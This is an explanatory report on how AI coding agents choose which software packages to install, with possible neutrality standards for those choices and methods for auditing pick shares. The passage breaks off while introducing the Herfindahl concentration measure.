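# How AI Coding Assistants Influence Which Software Packages Are Adopted

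## How coding assistants choose software packages

AI coding assistants use large language models to write or change code at a user's request. *The Design Space of LLM-Based AI Coding Assistants* (Lau and Guo, 2025) surveyed 90 such systems and included general chatbots like ChatGPT because people also use them to write code. Almost all modern programs use code from packages, which other people publish for anyone to reuse. An assistant that writes a program therefore has to name packages, and newer assistants also install and configure them. Developers used to choose packages themselves, with help from search engines, forums and colleagues. Many now leave these choices to the assistant, and together the choices affect which packages become widely used.

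### Packages, registries and what an install does

In this report, "package" and "library" both mean a named, published bundle of reusable code that other programs can install. Developers install packages by name from a public service called a registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Anyone can open an account on either and publish a package. A program's dependencies are the packages it needs in order to run or be built. Those packages have dependencies of their own, called transitive dependencies, so one install command can bring in hundreds of packages that the developer never named.

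Each release of a package has a version number, usually three numbers separated by dots. By common convention, an increase in the first number means that the release may break programs written for the previous one. A project's manifest file (package.json in npm projects) lists the packages to install, often with a range of acceptable versions. For example, "^4.1.0" allows any version from 4.1.0 up to, but not including, 5.0.0. A lock file records the exact versions that the installer selected. A package choice therefore lasts beyond the session in which someone made it, because every colleague and server that later installs the project gets the same packages.

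Installing a package can also run a stranger's code. Until July 2026, the command "npm install" ran any preinstall, install or postinstall script in a project's dependencies, which can number in the hundreds or thousands (Rojas, *Typing one install command has run strangers' code on developer machines*, 2026). GitHub, which owns npm, called these scripts the "single largest code-execution surface in the npm ecosystem" (The Hacker News, *GitHub to Disable npm Install Scripts by Default*, 2026). Attackers liked them because they didn't have to wait for somebody to run the package itself, according to GitHub's review of recent attacks. From version 12, npm blocks dependencies' scripts unless the project allows them (GitHub, *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation*, 2026). Developers can approve trusted packages with one command, and npm writes the approvals into package.json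 (GitHub, *upcoming breaking changes for npm v12*, 2026).

Requiring approval for install scripts still leaves other ways for a package to run code. A package's ordinary code runs with the developer's own permissions as soon as the program or its tests load it. Several popular packages need their install scripts, so approvals will be routine, and an AI agent with unrestricted command-line access can run the approval command as easily as the install command. Python's installer still runs a package's build code when the package comes only in source form.

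### Autocomplete, chat and agents

Lau and Guo divide the history of AI coding assistants into an autocomplete era (2021–2022), a chat era (2023–2024) and a turn towards autonomous agents (2024–2025). These shifts changed who chooses a package and what the user sees before the choice takes effect.

| Form | Who settles on the package | What the user sees first |
|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | Usually the developer, though the tool may finish the line that loads a package | The suggested line, and the install command, which the developer types |
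| Chat | The model proposes and the user decides | The whole answer, because the user has to copy the code and run the install |
| Coding agent | The model, unless the request or the project's instructions name a package | A prompt to approve the install command, or only the finished change |

*Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) defines a coding agent as a language model that runs in a loop, with access to tools, to complete a goal. Ordinary software called a harness sends the model the task and a list of tools, carries out any tool calls in the reply, such as editing a file or running a command, and sends back the results. The loop repeats until the model's reply marks the task as complete. An install command is one of these tool calls, in what may be a long series. In "vibe coding", where people build software by prompting alone, the user never looks at the code.

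### One request, from prompt to committed code

In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 2,430 open-ended prompts like "add a database" in four small new projects. No prompt named a product. Their results illustrate several of the steps below, but the models date from early 2026 and newer ones have replaced them. A second Claude Code process extracted the main recommendation from each response, so the figures count recommendations, not verified installs.

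Along with the user's request, the harness sends the model a system prompt written by the agent's maker and any guidance file it finds in the project, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. A line about preferred tools in the system prompt would reach every user of the product. Developers use guidance files to record a project's commands and conventions in plain language. If the file tells the agent to use PostgreSQL, a widely used free database, the agent will probably use it. Agents sometimes write these files themselves, as Robbes and colleagues note, so a package that an agent picked earlier can later become a project rule. Most established projects had no such file as of July 2026. Nesbitt (2026), in *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages*, found one in 353 of 5,682 repositories (project folders with their full history) behind the most-depended-on packages, or 6.21%.

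Next the agent reads the repository. If the manifest already lists a database library, the agent will usually use that one. Even in an almost empty project, the language and framework influence its choice. When Ong and Vikati asked how to put a project online, Claude Code picked the hosting service Vercel in every response for the JavaScript projects it could deploy there, and Railway in 82% of responses for the Python project. The wording of the question mattered less. Across five phrasings, the pick stayed the same 76% of the time on average.

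If neither the instructions nor the repository settles it, the name comes largely from the model's training. A package with years of tutorials and public code behind it appears often in the training data; one released after the data ends does not appear at all. Post-training, the later stage in which developers adjust a model with human ratings or automatic rewards, can shift the balance again. Ong and Vikati could not separate these influences from quality. A tool that Claude Code picks nine times in ten may be the best one, or may only be the most written about. (The name may also belong to no existing package.)

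The agent can get more recent information by searching the web or opening documentation, but any bias in the search results and vendors' pages can then affect its choice. An audit has to measure how often agents do this. Plugins can also influence the choice. Many use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to models. A database company's plugin adds that company's commands and descriptions to the text the model reads when it chooses, which plausibly favours the company's product, even if nobody intended it to.

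In Ong and Vikati's example, the agent responds to a vague request by choosing PostgreSQL with Drizzle, a package that lets JavaScript code work with database tables. The agent installs Drizzle, writes a description of the tables and sets up the connection. It has thus chosen both a database and a package, and an audit that records only one of them misses half of the choice.

The harness may ask the user for permission before installing a package. The user then sees a command with one package name and can accept or refuse it, but the command alone doesn't list alternatives or explain the choice. Users who trust the agent can set the harness to accept every tool call. After the install, the agent writes code that loads the package, then runs the tests. Any error message goes back to the model, which may repair the code or switch packages. Ease of installation can therefore affect which package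 the agent ends up using, and asking a chatbot a single question would not reveal this effect.

Finally, the agent saves the change as a commit and often opens a pull request, a proposed change that someone can review before it joins the project. The new dependency is easy to overlook among the other changes. About 87% of pull requests that agents start change more than one file, compared with 79% of others (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*). A second person may never review the change. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) examined 268 merged agent pull requests in repositories that belonged to organisations or had at least ten stars (users' bookmarks), and found that a human other than the author had reviewed 44% of them. The people who ran the agents may have read the rest.

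### What earlier routes offered

Before coding assistants, a developer looking for a package might use a search engine, which returned a page of links, some of them advertisements, and open a few. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, showed competing answers with votes, dates and objections. Package registries and related sites ranked packages by downloads or showed the date of the latest release. These sources were not neutral, because rankings favored packages that were already popular, and companies with money bought advertisements and sent speakers to conferences. But developers could see rival packages side by side, and they still had to type the install command themselves, which gave them a chance to reconsider.

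An agent usually settles on one answer and acts on it, as a colleague might. But a good colleague knows the project and has to live with the consequences, and a colleague at another company would recommend something else, whereas one model serves a great many companies. Comparing projects in the same language, Ong and Vikati found that three Claude models agreed on the top tool in 18 of 20 categories. That is unsurprising for models with shared training data, but it means that a single preference can affect a very large number of projects and perhaps return in the training data of later models.

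### How much code agents write

The available figures count pull requests or commits, and nobody has counted lines of code. Nearly all the figures are lower bounds, because they include only work that carries a detectable trace of an agent.

GitHub's annual activity report, *Octoverse* (2026), gives the largest figure. Agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). The September share amounted to 110 million pull requests. GitHub's activity totals generally include private repositories, which outsiders cannot inspect.

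For public code the share is lower. Amplifying's November edition found an agent's mark on 21% of 1,805 public pull requests, and on 30.1% of all October pull requests in the 32 programming languages it tracks. A newer sample, taken on December 1, gives 17.8% of 1,990 (Amplifying, 2026). These samples are small and each was taken at a particular moment, so they do not show a decline. A fair estimate is that agents visibly take part in between a sixth and a third of new public pull requests. The public record also covers only a small part of all pull requests. The six main agents in Amplifying's tables marked about 2.1 million public pull requests a week in late October, which comes to less than a tenth of GitHub's monthly total.

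Estimates based on commit counts are lower still, and they disagree. AI Focus' *damn claude, that's a lot of commits* (2026) put all AI coding tools at roughly 5% of public GitHub commits in the week of March 16, with 2.6 million from Claude Code alone. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched an archive of more than 180 million repositories and found only about 320,000 agent commits a month at the peak. They warn that recent commits are added to the archive late, but the gaps they describe (15–46% of commits in the affected period) are far too small to explain the difference. Amplifying's count of 3 million weekly commits for Claude Code supports the higher estimate. Khosravani and Mockus' study is more useful for showing how much a single detection method misses. A search for Claude Code's account name found only 3.3% of the commits that the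 combined methods found. The study's often-quoted finding that the agent share of non-bot commits rose from 1.6% to 6.7% between December 2025 and March 2026 covers only projects with at least one agent commit.

Nesbitt's count may be the most relevant to package adoption because it covers code that other software depends on. The share of commits with a declared AI contribution rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. Many of these commits had a human author who credited an assistant. Most changes to a program add no dependency, so a commit or pull request by an agent does not necessarily involve choosing a package.

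### When "gatekeeper" is the right word

Ong and Vikati call Claude Code a new gatekeeper. The word fits when a user asks for a function and accepts the product the agent installs without looking further. In their study, Claude Code made 125 database picks and never chose MongoDB, a well-known database, though it offered MongoDB as a second choice 17 times. Users who accept the finished change without reading the answer would not see that MongoDB was an option.

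Sometimes a coding assistant doesn't choose the package because someone else already has. The user may name one, the project may already contain one, or an employer may permit installs only from an approved list. In 204 of 2,430 runs, Claude Code stopped to ask a question or request permission, which returned at least part of the decision to the user. In 252 of the 2,073 responses with an identifiable pick, it built its own solution. These cases are hard to classify because every vendor in the category loses but no rival gains.

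Even at its strongest the gate is only a default, since the package stays on the registry, one command away. Nor is the keeper always the model. A pick that follows from the system prompt traces back to the agent's maker, and one that follows from AGENTS.md traces back to the project. An auditor who uses the word should therefore say which agent and settings it covers, and how far its users check. (In European Union law "gatekeeper" has a separate meaning, as a formal status for certain large platforms.)

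## Choosing a standard of neutrality

When Claude Code repeatedly chooses Vercel for JavaScript projects, it could be showing favouritism or giving good advice, and an auditor can't tell which by counting picks. The auditor first needs a neutrality standard, a stated rule for what counts as fair treatment of competing packages. Six are worth considering: equal treatment of equivalent packages, loyalty to the user's interest, no preference for the maker's own products, disclosure of payment and affiliation, variety across users, and minimum safety (the package exists, has an active maintainer and has no known security holes). A single install can meet some of these standards and breach others.

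Most of the arguments about them are older than coding assistants. They began as arguments about Google.

### The search-neutrality debate

In June 2006 Google changed its ranking algorithm, and Foundem, a British price-comparison site, fell from the top three results to a rank in the 70s. Yahoo and Microsoft still ranked it highly. Foundem's founders then started a movement for "search neutrality" (Phillips-Brown, 2023, *Algorithmic neutrality*). They wanted search engines to rank pages only by relevance.

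Bracha and Pasquale (2008), in *Federal Search Commission?*, argued that the law should put some limits on how search engines manipulate and structure their results. The paper's 2007 draft also argued that the free-speech clause of the US Constitution does not forbid such limits. Goldman (2007), in *Pasquale & Bracha on Regulating Search Engines*, objected that Bracha and Pasquale wrote mainly about companies that suppress a particular site deliberately and by hand. The objection also applies to coding assistants, because an assistant's training can leave a product like MongoDB unpicked without anybody intending it. A useful standard therefore has to judge what an assistant picks, regardless of anyone's motives.

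In *Some Skepticism About Search Neutrality*, Grimmelmann (2010), the best-known sceptic, identified eight meanings of search neutrality and rejected them all as a basis for regulation. The Technium's *No Search Neutrality, Please* lists them: equality among sites, objectivity, absence of bias, protection of sites' traffic, relevance, no self-interest, transparent algorithms, and no special treatment of individual sites. Grimmelmann thought some of these were too vague to measure and others measured the wrong thing. Regulators need an objective standard, which is hard to set when a search engine has to guess what very different users want. He also suspected that neutrality rules would protect websites more than the people searching. In his view, antitrust law would still apply to search engines, and he called disclosure of commercial ties that affect rankings a "standard, sensible policy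 response".

American regulators sided with the sceptics. According to Crane's *After Search Neutrality*, the Federal Trade Commission closed its investigation of Google in January 2013 and declined to create a search-neutrality principle under antitrust law. Pasquale's *Paradoxes of Digital Antitrust* (2013) faulted the commission for failing to explain its inaction, which is a good reason for an auditor to publish the standard before the results. The European Union, by contrast, fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for ranking its own shopping service above more deserving rivals. But the rule Google broke covered only how a company treats its own products, and no regulator fined it for treating websites unequally in general.

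### Does every recommendation discriminate?

"Of course Google differentiates among sites," Grimmelmann wrote, adding that people used it for that reason. Likewise, an assistant that has to add a database to a project must choose one product over the others, so it makes no sense to demand that it not discriminate among them.

Phillips-Brown accepts much of this. On his definition, a system is neutral only if values outside its aim play no role in its results. He then argues that strict neutrality is impossible for search, because relevance has several dimensions, such as popularity and informativeness, and the aim of relevance does not determine how much each should count. A package's fitness for a task also has several dimensions. One package may be faster and another better documented, and which is fitter depends on how much speed and documentation count. The user's purpose sometimes settles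 that, but a request like "Add a database" does not.

Choosing at random doesn't help either, because a draw that is neutral between packages may not be neutral between companies. Phillips-Brown's example is a newspaper that draws lots among election candidates, but the same problem arises with packages. Suppose six packages are equally good, and one company makes two of them while another makes four. A draw among the packages gives the first company a 1/3 chance and the second a 2/3 chance. A draw between the companies gives each a 1/2 chance, but then each of the first company's packages has a 1/4 chance and each of the second's has a 1/8 chance.

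Most complaints of bias still hold, because outside values can enter a system in two ways. They can override its aim, as when a search engine ranks its owner's inferior product first, or they can complement the aim by deciding what it leaves open. People can object to any overriding, because it is avoidable. No system can avoid relying on outside values where its aim leaves a choice open, so the only sensible complaint in those cases is about which values it uses.

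*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that AI systems cannot be fully neutral on politics but can approximate neutrality to varying degrees. It also points out that taking no position favours whichever side is already stronger. An assistant that declined to name a database would probably send many users to the most famous one. The analogy is loose because an auditor can benchmark software packages but not ideologies.

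Equal treatment of all packages therefore fails as a standard, as Grimmelmann argued. Equal treatment of equivalent packages still works as a rule for ties, provided that the auditor defines a tie. The objection doesn't apply to loyalty, which requires the assistant to discriminate among packages on the user's behalf. The standards for the assistant maker's own products, disclosure and safety limit how an assistant chooses but still allow it to choose, and variety concerns the spread of picks across many users.

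### Equal treatment of equivalent packages

Two packages are equivalent for a task if both meet every stated requirement and neither beats the other by more than a margin fixed in advance. Equal treatment then requires the assistant to pick them at rates that differ by no more than a set tolerance over many runs. A stricter standard requires the pick to stay the same when a detail that should not matter changes, such as the package's name in a supplied description. Fisher and colleagues define a comparable "uniform neutrality" for users, under which system M should give roughly the same answer to question x whether the metadata about the user is K or L, written M(x|K) ≈ M(x|L).

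The main argument for equal treatment is that it would help new packages. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2025) describes a loop in which models support popular programming languages better because those languages are common in the training data, and this support makes them more popular. The same loop plausibly affects packages. Equal treatment would at least keep it from deciding between equally suitable packages.

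Real ties may be rare, because a package with more users has had more people finding its bugs, so its popularity may be a merit. An auditor can address this by measuring the merits directly, for example by how quickly maintainers fix reported bugs. If the popular package does better, the two are not equivalent and the rule does not apply. Giving the package credit for its user count as well would count the same merit twice. Early search engines made a related mistake. In Phillips-Brown's account, they relied so heavily on the number of links to a page that they overrated dominant voices. Measuring merits directly requires good data, and many small packages will have little.

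### Loyalty to the user

Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020), in *AI loyalty*, call an AI system loyal to the degree that its design minimises conflicts of interest, makes the remaining ones transparent, and puts the user's interests first. They were writing about consumer assistants like Siri, which they compared with doctors and lawyers, who owe their clients a duty of loyalty. Under one possible minimal test for packages, an assistant fails if it picks a package when another is at least as good on every need the user has stated and clearly better on one.

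A coding agent acts for its user, often without supervision, so it is more like a lawyer than Siri was. In *Speech Engines*, Grimmelmann argues that search engines are best understood as advisors that help users reach their own goals. This view is close to that of the advocates of loyalty, even though Grimmelmann is the chief sceptic about neutrality, which is a fairly strong reason to build an audit around loyalty.

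Nobody can observe a user's "best interest". Aguirre and colleagues acknowledge that a user's interests may conflict with each other or harm other people. A developer may want the feature finished today while the employer cares about upkeep in three years. They suggest separating clear disloyalty, such as a worse choice that earns the system's creator a kickback, from cases where the user's interests are under-specified. The minimal test catches clear failures but misses a lot of mediocre advice. For cases this test misses, they would prefer to let users adjust the trade-offs, such as those between price, speed and privacy, which also answers Phillips-Brown's question about who sets the weights.

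### The maker's products, and who paid

An audit would find own-product preference if a model picks its maker's or an affiliate's products more often than unaffiliated models do on the same task. The argument against this preference is that the same company gives the advice and profits from the sale, and the user can rarely tell when the profit has affected the advice.

Manne and Wright argued that supporters of search neutrality had not established that the bias harmed anyone. Grimmelmann, defending Google over Foundem, asked who was to say that Yahoo was right to rank the site highly when Google didn't. The same objection applies to comparing models, because rival models may be wrong about a maker's product or have less information about it. A gap between models is therefore a reason to test how well the product suits the user, but it doesn't by itself show that the recommendation was wrong.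 If the maker's product best meets the user's stated needs, the user has lost nothing. Crane proposes distinguishing promotion from demotion, which an audit can do by recording which rivals lose share as well as how much the maker's product gains.

Disclosure is a less demanding standard. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) proposes that when commercial considerations materially influence what a system recommends, users should be able to distinguish that influence from the rest of its output. A coding agent has to show the notice before it installs the package, in a place where someone will see it, such as the permission prompt. Conventional advertising rules are written for visible advertisements that someone can label, but a model's answer may not contain one, because the influence can lie in the probabilities the model uses to generate the whole answer.

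Aguirre and colleagues doubt that disclosure does much good by itself, because companies hide it in terms of use that few people read or show it so often that people dismiss it, as they do with privacy notices. Fisher and colleagues add that a biased model can sway even people who know about the bias. Makers also have a reason to avoid disclosure. In an experiment by Qin and colleagues, cited in *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), users trusted the AI less when an advertising disclosure was attached to a product they had explicitly sought, because they saw the AI as less neutral. That drop in trust suggests that the disclosure worked. Even when users ignore the notices, disclosure gives auditors a record of who pays whom, which they need for the own-product test.

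### Variety, and many projects with one adviser

Under the variety standard, no single package should take more than a set share of picks across users when several are nearly equivalent. Fisher and colleagues' version compares models, and the variance of their answers to the same question should exceed some threshold k. An assistant could pass every other test in this section on every project and still fail on variety.

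Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, distinguishes two dangers: many projects depending on the same component, which creates a single point of failure, and many people relying on the same decision rule, which leads them to make the same mistakes. Coding assistants could cause both. Burtch compared 61,565 public Python submissions to 285 data-science competitions from 2019 to mid-2026. Their wording grew more alike after ChatGPT's release, but their overall approaches did not. By May 2026, 91.9% of submissions that set a random seed (an arbitrary starting number) used 42. Burtch's explanation is that people keep the choices they care about and delegate the rest, which then converge on defaults. The competitions reward originality, so ordinary work may converge more. If this explanation holds, package choices are at risk of converging on defaults when users don't name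 a package.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that 1,000 projects need a package and that any package has a 1% chance of a disastrous hole in a given year. The expected damage is ten projects a year, however the projects are divided among packages. If they all use one package, a hole affects all 1,000 at once, in about one year in a hundred. If they are spread evenly over ten packages with independent faults, at least one hole appears in nearly one year in ten, but it usually affects only 100 projects. Variety therefore replaces rare, large disasters with smaller, more frequent ones, which is better if a simultaneous failure does extra harm, for instance because the same few specialists have to repair everything.

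*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) makes the bolder claim that sharing an algorithm can make decisions worse on average even when nothing unusual goes wrong. In its model, two firms hire one candidate each, in random order. Each firm can use its own error-prone ranking or a more accurate one that both can share. If both use the shared ranking, the second firm gets that ranking's runner-up. With an independent ranking, the second firm would often have a different first choice, and under the paper's conditions that first choice is better on average than a runner-up. The paper proves that, for some levels of accuracy, each firm does best by adopting the shared ranking, although both would be better off if neither did.

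This result does not carry over to packages. Only one firm can hire a given candidate, but any number of projects can install the same package, so no project has to take its second choice. Even for hiring, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the modeled markets.

A better argument for variety comes from *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), which is skeptical of most of the critics' arguments. It rejects the claim that a shared algorithm shuts more people out of jobs, but takes failure to explore more seriously. Suppose many people choose in turn between two options, each taking whichever has the better average result so far. If the better option's early results are bad enough, everyone abandons it and nobody finds out that it was better.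 Separate groups that see only their own results give it several chances. In simulations of 1,000 choices, more groups meant fewer failures to identify the better option, and a theorem extends the result to any sufficiently long sequence of choices. The result assumes that everyone can choose any option regardless of what others do, which is true of packages but not of hiring.

The theorem still gives only limited support for variety. Hedden and Raghavan note that a little randomness, or a minority who ignore the recommendations, can provide enough exploration, and Claude Code's picks already vary somewhat with the wording of a request. The model also assumes that people see how earlier choices turned out, whereas public code mostly shows what people used. Exploration also requires somebody to take the option that looks worse. Hedden and Raghavan observe that nobody buys a probably inferior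 car to inform future buyers. Few developers would install a package for that reason either. Variety is much easier to defend when the options are nearly tied, because the user gives up little or nothing.

### A safety floor

An assistant's recommendation meets the minimum standard if, at the time of the answer, the package is on the registry, its maintainers have responded to reports within a set period, and the version to be installed has no published vulnerability. Almost all users would want at least this much, and public records are enough to check most of these conditions.

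Phillips-Brown's treatment of truth suggests that it is not biased to exclude a package that fails. In December 2016, Google's top result for a question about whether the Holocaust happened was a neo-Nazi page denying it. Google defended the ranking on the ground that the page was relevant. A search engine that aims at truth as well as relevance can demote such a page without bias. A coding assistant can likewise include safety in its aim and exclude unsafe packages without bias.

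The floor's thresholds are hard to set. A small, finished package may need no new release for two years, so a rule based on release dates would favour big projects that release often. The definition above therefore uses responses to reports. Known vulnerabilities are also an imperfect measure, because researchers look hardest at popular packages and an obscure one may look secure only because nobody has checked it. The existence of a package proves very little, since anyone can register a name. The floor can rule packages out, but it gives no basis for choosing between packages that pass.

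### Two packages for one job

Suppose two packages read spreadsheets into a program. Package A has 50 times as many users as package B, and B is twice as fast. A user asks a coding assistant only for a way to import some files.

The assistant should check that a package meets a minimum safety standard before weighing its other qualities. If B's only maintainer has stopped answering security reports, the assistant should install A, no matter how fast B is. The discussion below assumes that both packages meet this standard.

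Under equal treatment, whether the two packages count as equivalent depends largely on the files being imported. If A needs a fifth of a second, the difference in speed probably falls within the auditor's margin. If the packages also match on everything else, each should get about half the picks, regardless of how many users A has. If the import runs for an hour every night, the packages are not equivalent and the rule does not apply.

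An assistant loyal to the user should recommend B for the nightly import unless A is better on something else the user needs. For the small files, A may be the better choice if its larger community really makes problems easier to solve. If the request doesn't make the size of the files clear, the assistant should check it, ask the user, or at least say what it assumed.

The own-product standard applies only when an assistant's maker owns one of the packages. Suppose the maker has bought B, and its model picks B in 70% of runs while unaffiliated models pick it in 30%. The 40-point gap is a reason to run a fitness test. For the nightly import, that test could well show that the maker's model is right and that the others are picking what is popular. A disclosure standard would permit either pick, as long as the user learns who owns B before the install.

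The variety standard favors B. A hole in A would affect about 50 times as many users as one in B, so an assistant concerned with the whole ecosystem might send more than half of its undecided users to B. Under equal treatment, it would send half of them to B. Under loyalty to the user, it would send B none of the users whom A serves better.

The most defensible order puts the safety floor first, then loyalty, and uses variety only to choose among packages that serve the user equally well. In Phillips-Brown's terms, variety may complement the user's interest but not override it, because someone who asks for help with spreadsheets has not agreed to accept a worse package for the sake of the ecosystem. Someone more worried about simultaneous failures could reasonably give variety more weight, but should then say how much speed or convenience each user may lose. When an auditor can test only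 one assistant, equal treatment is the simpler rule for ties. The rules on disclosure and on the maker's own products apply in every case.

| Standard | Kind of test | What counts as a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | Repeated runs of tasks for which the auditor has matched the packages on every stated need | Pick shares differ by more than the tolerance set in advance |
| Loyalty | Tasks with stated needs, plus benchmarks of the available packages | Another package is at least as good on every stated need and clearly better on one |
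| No own-product preference | The same tasks for the maker's model and for unaffiliated models, then a fitness test | The maker's model picks its own product more often, and fitness does not explain the gap |
| Disclosure | Comparison of known payments and affiliations with what the user sees before the install | The notice is missing, late or somewhere the user won't look |
| Variety | Pooled picks across many users, projects and models | One package exceeds the set share although others are close to equivalent |
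| Safety floor | Lookup of each name and version in registry and vulnerability records, as of the answer's date | The package is missing, has no active maintainer or has a published hole |

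## Measuring which packages an assistant picks

An auditor has to count what an assistant picks before testing it against most of these standards. The basic measure is pick share, the percentage of valid runs of a task in which the assistant chooses a given package or service. The two companies that have published the largest counts both sell services to the vendors whose products they count. Amplifying, which published Ong and Vikati's study of Claude Code, offers tool makers benchmarks of how often agents select their products. Armature, which published *Which tools do Claude Code, Codex and Cursor choose?* (2026), "sells growth services to dev tools" and describes the study as part of its work on influencing agents' choices. Both companies released the raw responses from these studies, so outsiders can check the counts. But both profit if vendors believe that agents' picks decide sales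 and that vendors can change those picks, so findings that support these beliefs need the most scrutiny.

### Tasks and repositories

An audit starts with tasks that leave the assistant a real choice. In *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions*, Lulla and Zhang (2026) set strict rules for such tasks in a plan they registered before collecting data. A task qualifies only if PyPI or npm offers a package that does the job and the description neither names a package nor hints at whether to use one. Colleagues who did not draft the description review it until they find no problems in two consecutive rounds. In one task, the agent must make a web server read incoming requests, either by importing a parser, such as h11 for Python, or by writing its own. Lulla and Zhang also drop a task if their rules cannot classify its trial answers without human judgment. This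 keeps the data clean but probably excludes many tasks in which agents combine packages with their own code.

The code already in a repository can determine which package an assistant picks. When Ong and Vikati asked how to build a web interface for their Python project, Claude Code always chose FastAPI, which the project already used. They acknowledge that such picks are tautological. Armature tried to avoid this problem by removing existing services from copies of its test repositories, so that the agent had to choose again, and by rejecting runs in which the remaining code still determined the choice. Armature had coding agents write the 75 test repositories, in ten languages, to match statistics from thousands of public ones, so the repositories may reflect some of the agents' own habits.

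Auditors should report each programming language separately. In Ong and Vikati's pooled figures for tools that connect programs to databases, SQLModel leads Drizzle by 29 answers to 27, out of 83. SQLModel works only in Python and Drizzle only in JavaScript or TypeScript, so no developer chooses between them. Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses*, a July 2026 repeat of the test on a newer Claude model, has a table that shows Drizzle replacing SQLModel as the top pick. But the leader changed only in the Python project, where SQLAlchemy overtook SQLModel. Drizzle led the JavaScript project in both tests.

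### Prompts and clean runs

A prompt should describe a need without naming a product, like Ong and Vikati's "how do i deploy this?" Ong and Vikati varied the wording of each request, and Armature also varied the type of user making it. Armature's "vibe-coder" describes only a symptom, the junior engineer usually names the kind of tool, the senior engineer gives precise requirements, and the engineer at a large company adds rules on compliance and purchasing.

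The language of the prompt can matter more than the phrasing. In *What Kimi K3 & GLM-5.2 Actually Choose*, Ong and Vikati (2026) asked three agents the same 60 questions in English and in Chinese, covering categories with serious Chinese competitors. Products made mainly for the Chinese market made up less than 2% of the picks in English and 20% to 31% in Chinese. An audit that uses only English prompts is therefore little help in predicting what assistants pick for people who use other languages.

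Each run has to start from the same state. In the February study, Ong and Vikati restored the project's files and deleted new ones between prompts. That does not clear anything stored outside the project, such as the agent's session history or tools it has installed machine-wide. After finding contamination, Amplifying had to redo the Python runs for its July study. For the English–Chinese comparison, Ong and Vikati started a new session for every prompt, gave each run its own profile, and removed folder names and settings that could reveal to the agent that it was being benchmarked.

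An assistant can pick different packages in identical runs. Three runs of the same prompt, on the same model and project, all agreed in 73% of the February cases, and two of the three agreed in another 25%. To estimate a package's share of picks to within ten percentage points when that share is near 50%, an auditor needs about 96 independent runs, or about 384 to estimate it to within five. Repeats of one prompt are far from independent, so spending on new tasks usually improves the estimate more than spending on more repeats.

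An unattended agent may also choose differently from one that can consult a user. Armature found that agents told to implement something immediately tended to build it themselves, because they could not ask permission to use an outside service. It therefore used Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash to simulate a user, who let the agent make a recommendation first and then accepted its top suggestion or told it to choose. The agent then sometimes chose Cloudflare R2 for file storage, where it had previously always used Amazon S3. Real users work in both ways, so an audit should report both results.

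The lack of a user probably also inflates Amplifying's counts of in-house code. In one July run, the model wrote its own login system and explained that Supabase, a hosted alternative, "needs an account and API keys only you can create".

### What counts as a pick

An auditor can record what the assistant recommends, as Ong and Vikati did, or what it installs. Armature's judge, another copy of Gemini, read both the conversation and the code changes. For packages, comparing the manifest and lock file before and after the run gives the most reliable record, including the version, which is needed to check the safety floor. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) reports that 2.46% of the package versions that agents added or updated in public pull requests already had a known vulnerability, compared with 1.64% for people, though their tasks may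 have been different. A hosted service may leave no trace in the manifest, so the auditor has to search the code and settings for it. The recommendation is still worth keeping, because comparing it with the install shows whether the agent told the user about every new package.

The auditor must also decide whether to count software, such as PostgreSQL, or the company that runs it for customers, such as Neon. Amplifying counts the software, and its July study recorded no picks for Neon in 45 database answers. Armature counts the provider, and Neon received 66% of its database picks, according to Pinggy's *What AI Coding Agents Pick When You Let Them Choose Your Stack* (2026), a software company's summary of the study. Both results could come from an agent that behaved the same way in each audit.

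A study also needs a rule for counting answers without a pick. Claude Code gave 357 such answers in February, including 204 in which it asked a question or requested permission. Those 204 are valid runs in which the agent chose nothing, whereas an empty response is a failed run. The choice of rule can change the main result. For feature flags, which turn a function on for only some users, Claude Code wrote its own code in 69% of the 80 usable answers but in only 41% of all 135 runs.

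Researchers then have to identify the package chosen in each answer. In Ong and Vikati's February study, Claude Code did this for its own output, and a manual check of 50 extractions found about 85% correct. *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (Ong, 2026) used pattern-matching software, which was no more reliable. A spot check suggested about 90% accuracy, but a full manual review then corrected 224 of 1,470 answers, or 15%. The best check so far comes from the English–Chinese comparison, in which two coders independently labeled the raw responses using written rules, without seeing the existing labels, and agreed on 59 of 60.

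### Shares, intervals and concentration

State-management tools keep track of data that several parts of a web page share. Ong and Vikati's February study has 88 usable answers in this category: 57 for Zustand (64.8%), 17 for TanStack Query (19.3%) and 14 for React Context (15.9%).

A 95% interval shows how far chance alone could have moved a share. Ong and Vikati use Wilson's formula, which still works for small samples and for shares near 0 or 1. If p is the observed share, n the number of answers and z = 1.96, the limits are

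(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For Zustand, with p = 0.648 and n = 88, the interval runs from 54.4% to 73.9%. Redux, a long-established rival, got no picks, and its interval runs from 0% to 4.2%.

Both intervals are too narrow because the formula treats the 88 answers as independent. Ong and Vikati gave three models the same ten combinations of project and phrasing, three times each. All three runs agreed in 87% of these sets, so the repeats added little information. If each set of three runs counts as one observation, n falls to 30 and Zustand's interval widens to roughly 47–79%. A better method is to resample whole tasks instead of single answers, or to fit a statistical model that gives each task its own baseline, as Lulla and Zhang plan to do. No interval of this kind accounts for extraction errors or for how results might differ on projects unlike the two tested.

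The leader's share is the simplest measure of concentration, but it ignores how the rivals divide the rest. The Herfindahl index, which economists use for markets, adds up the squares of all the shares:

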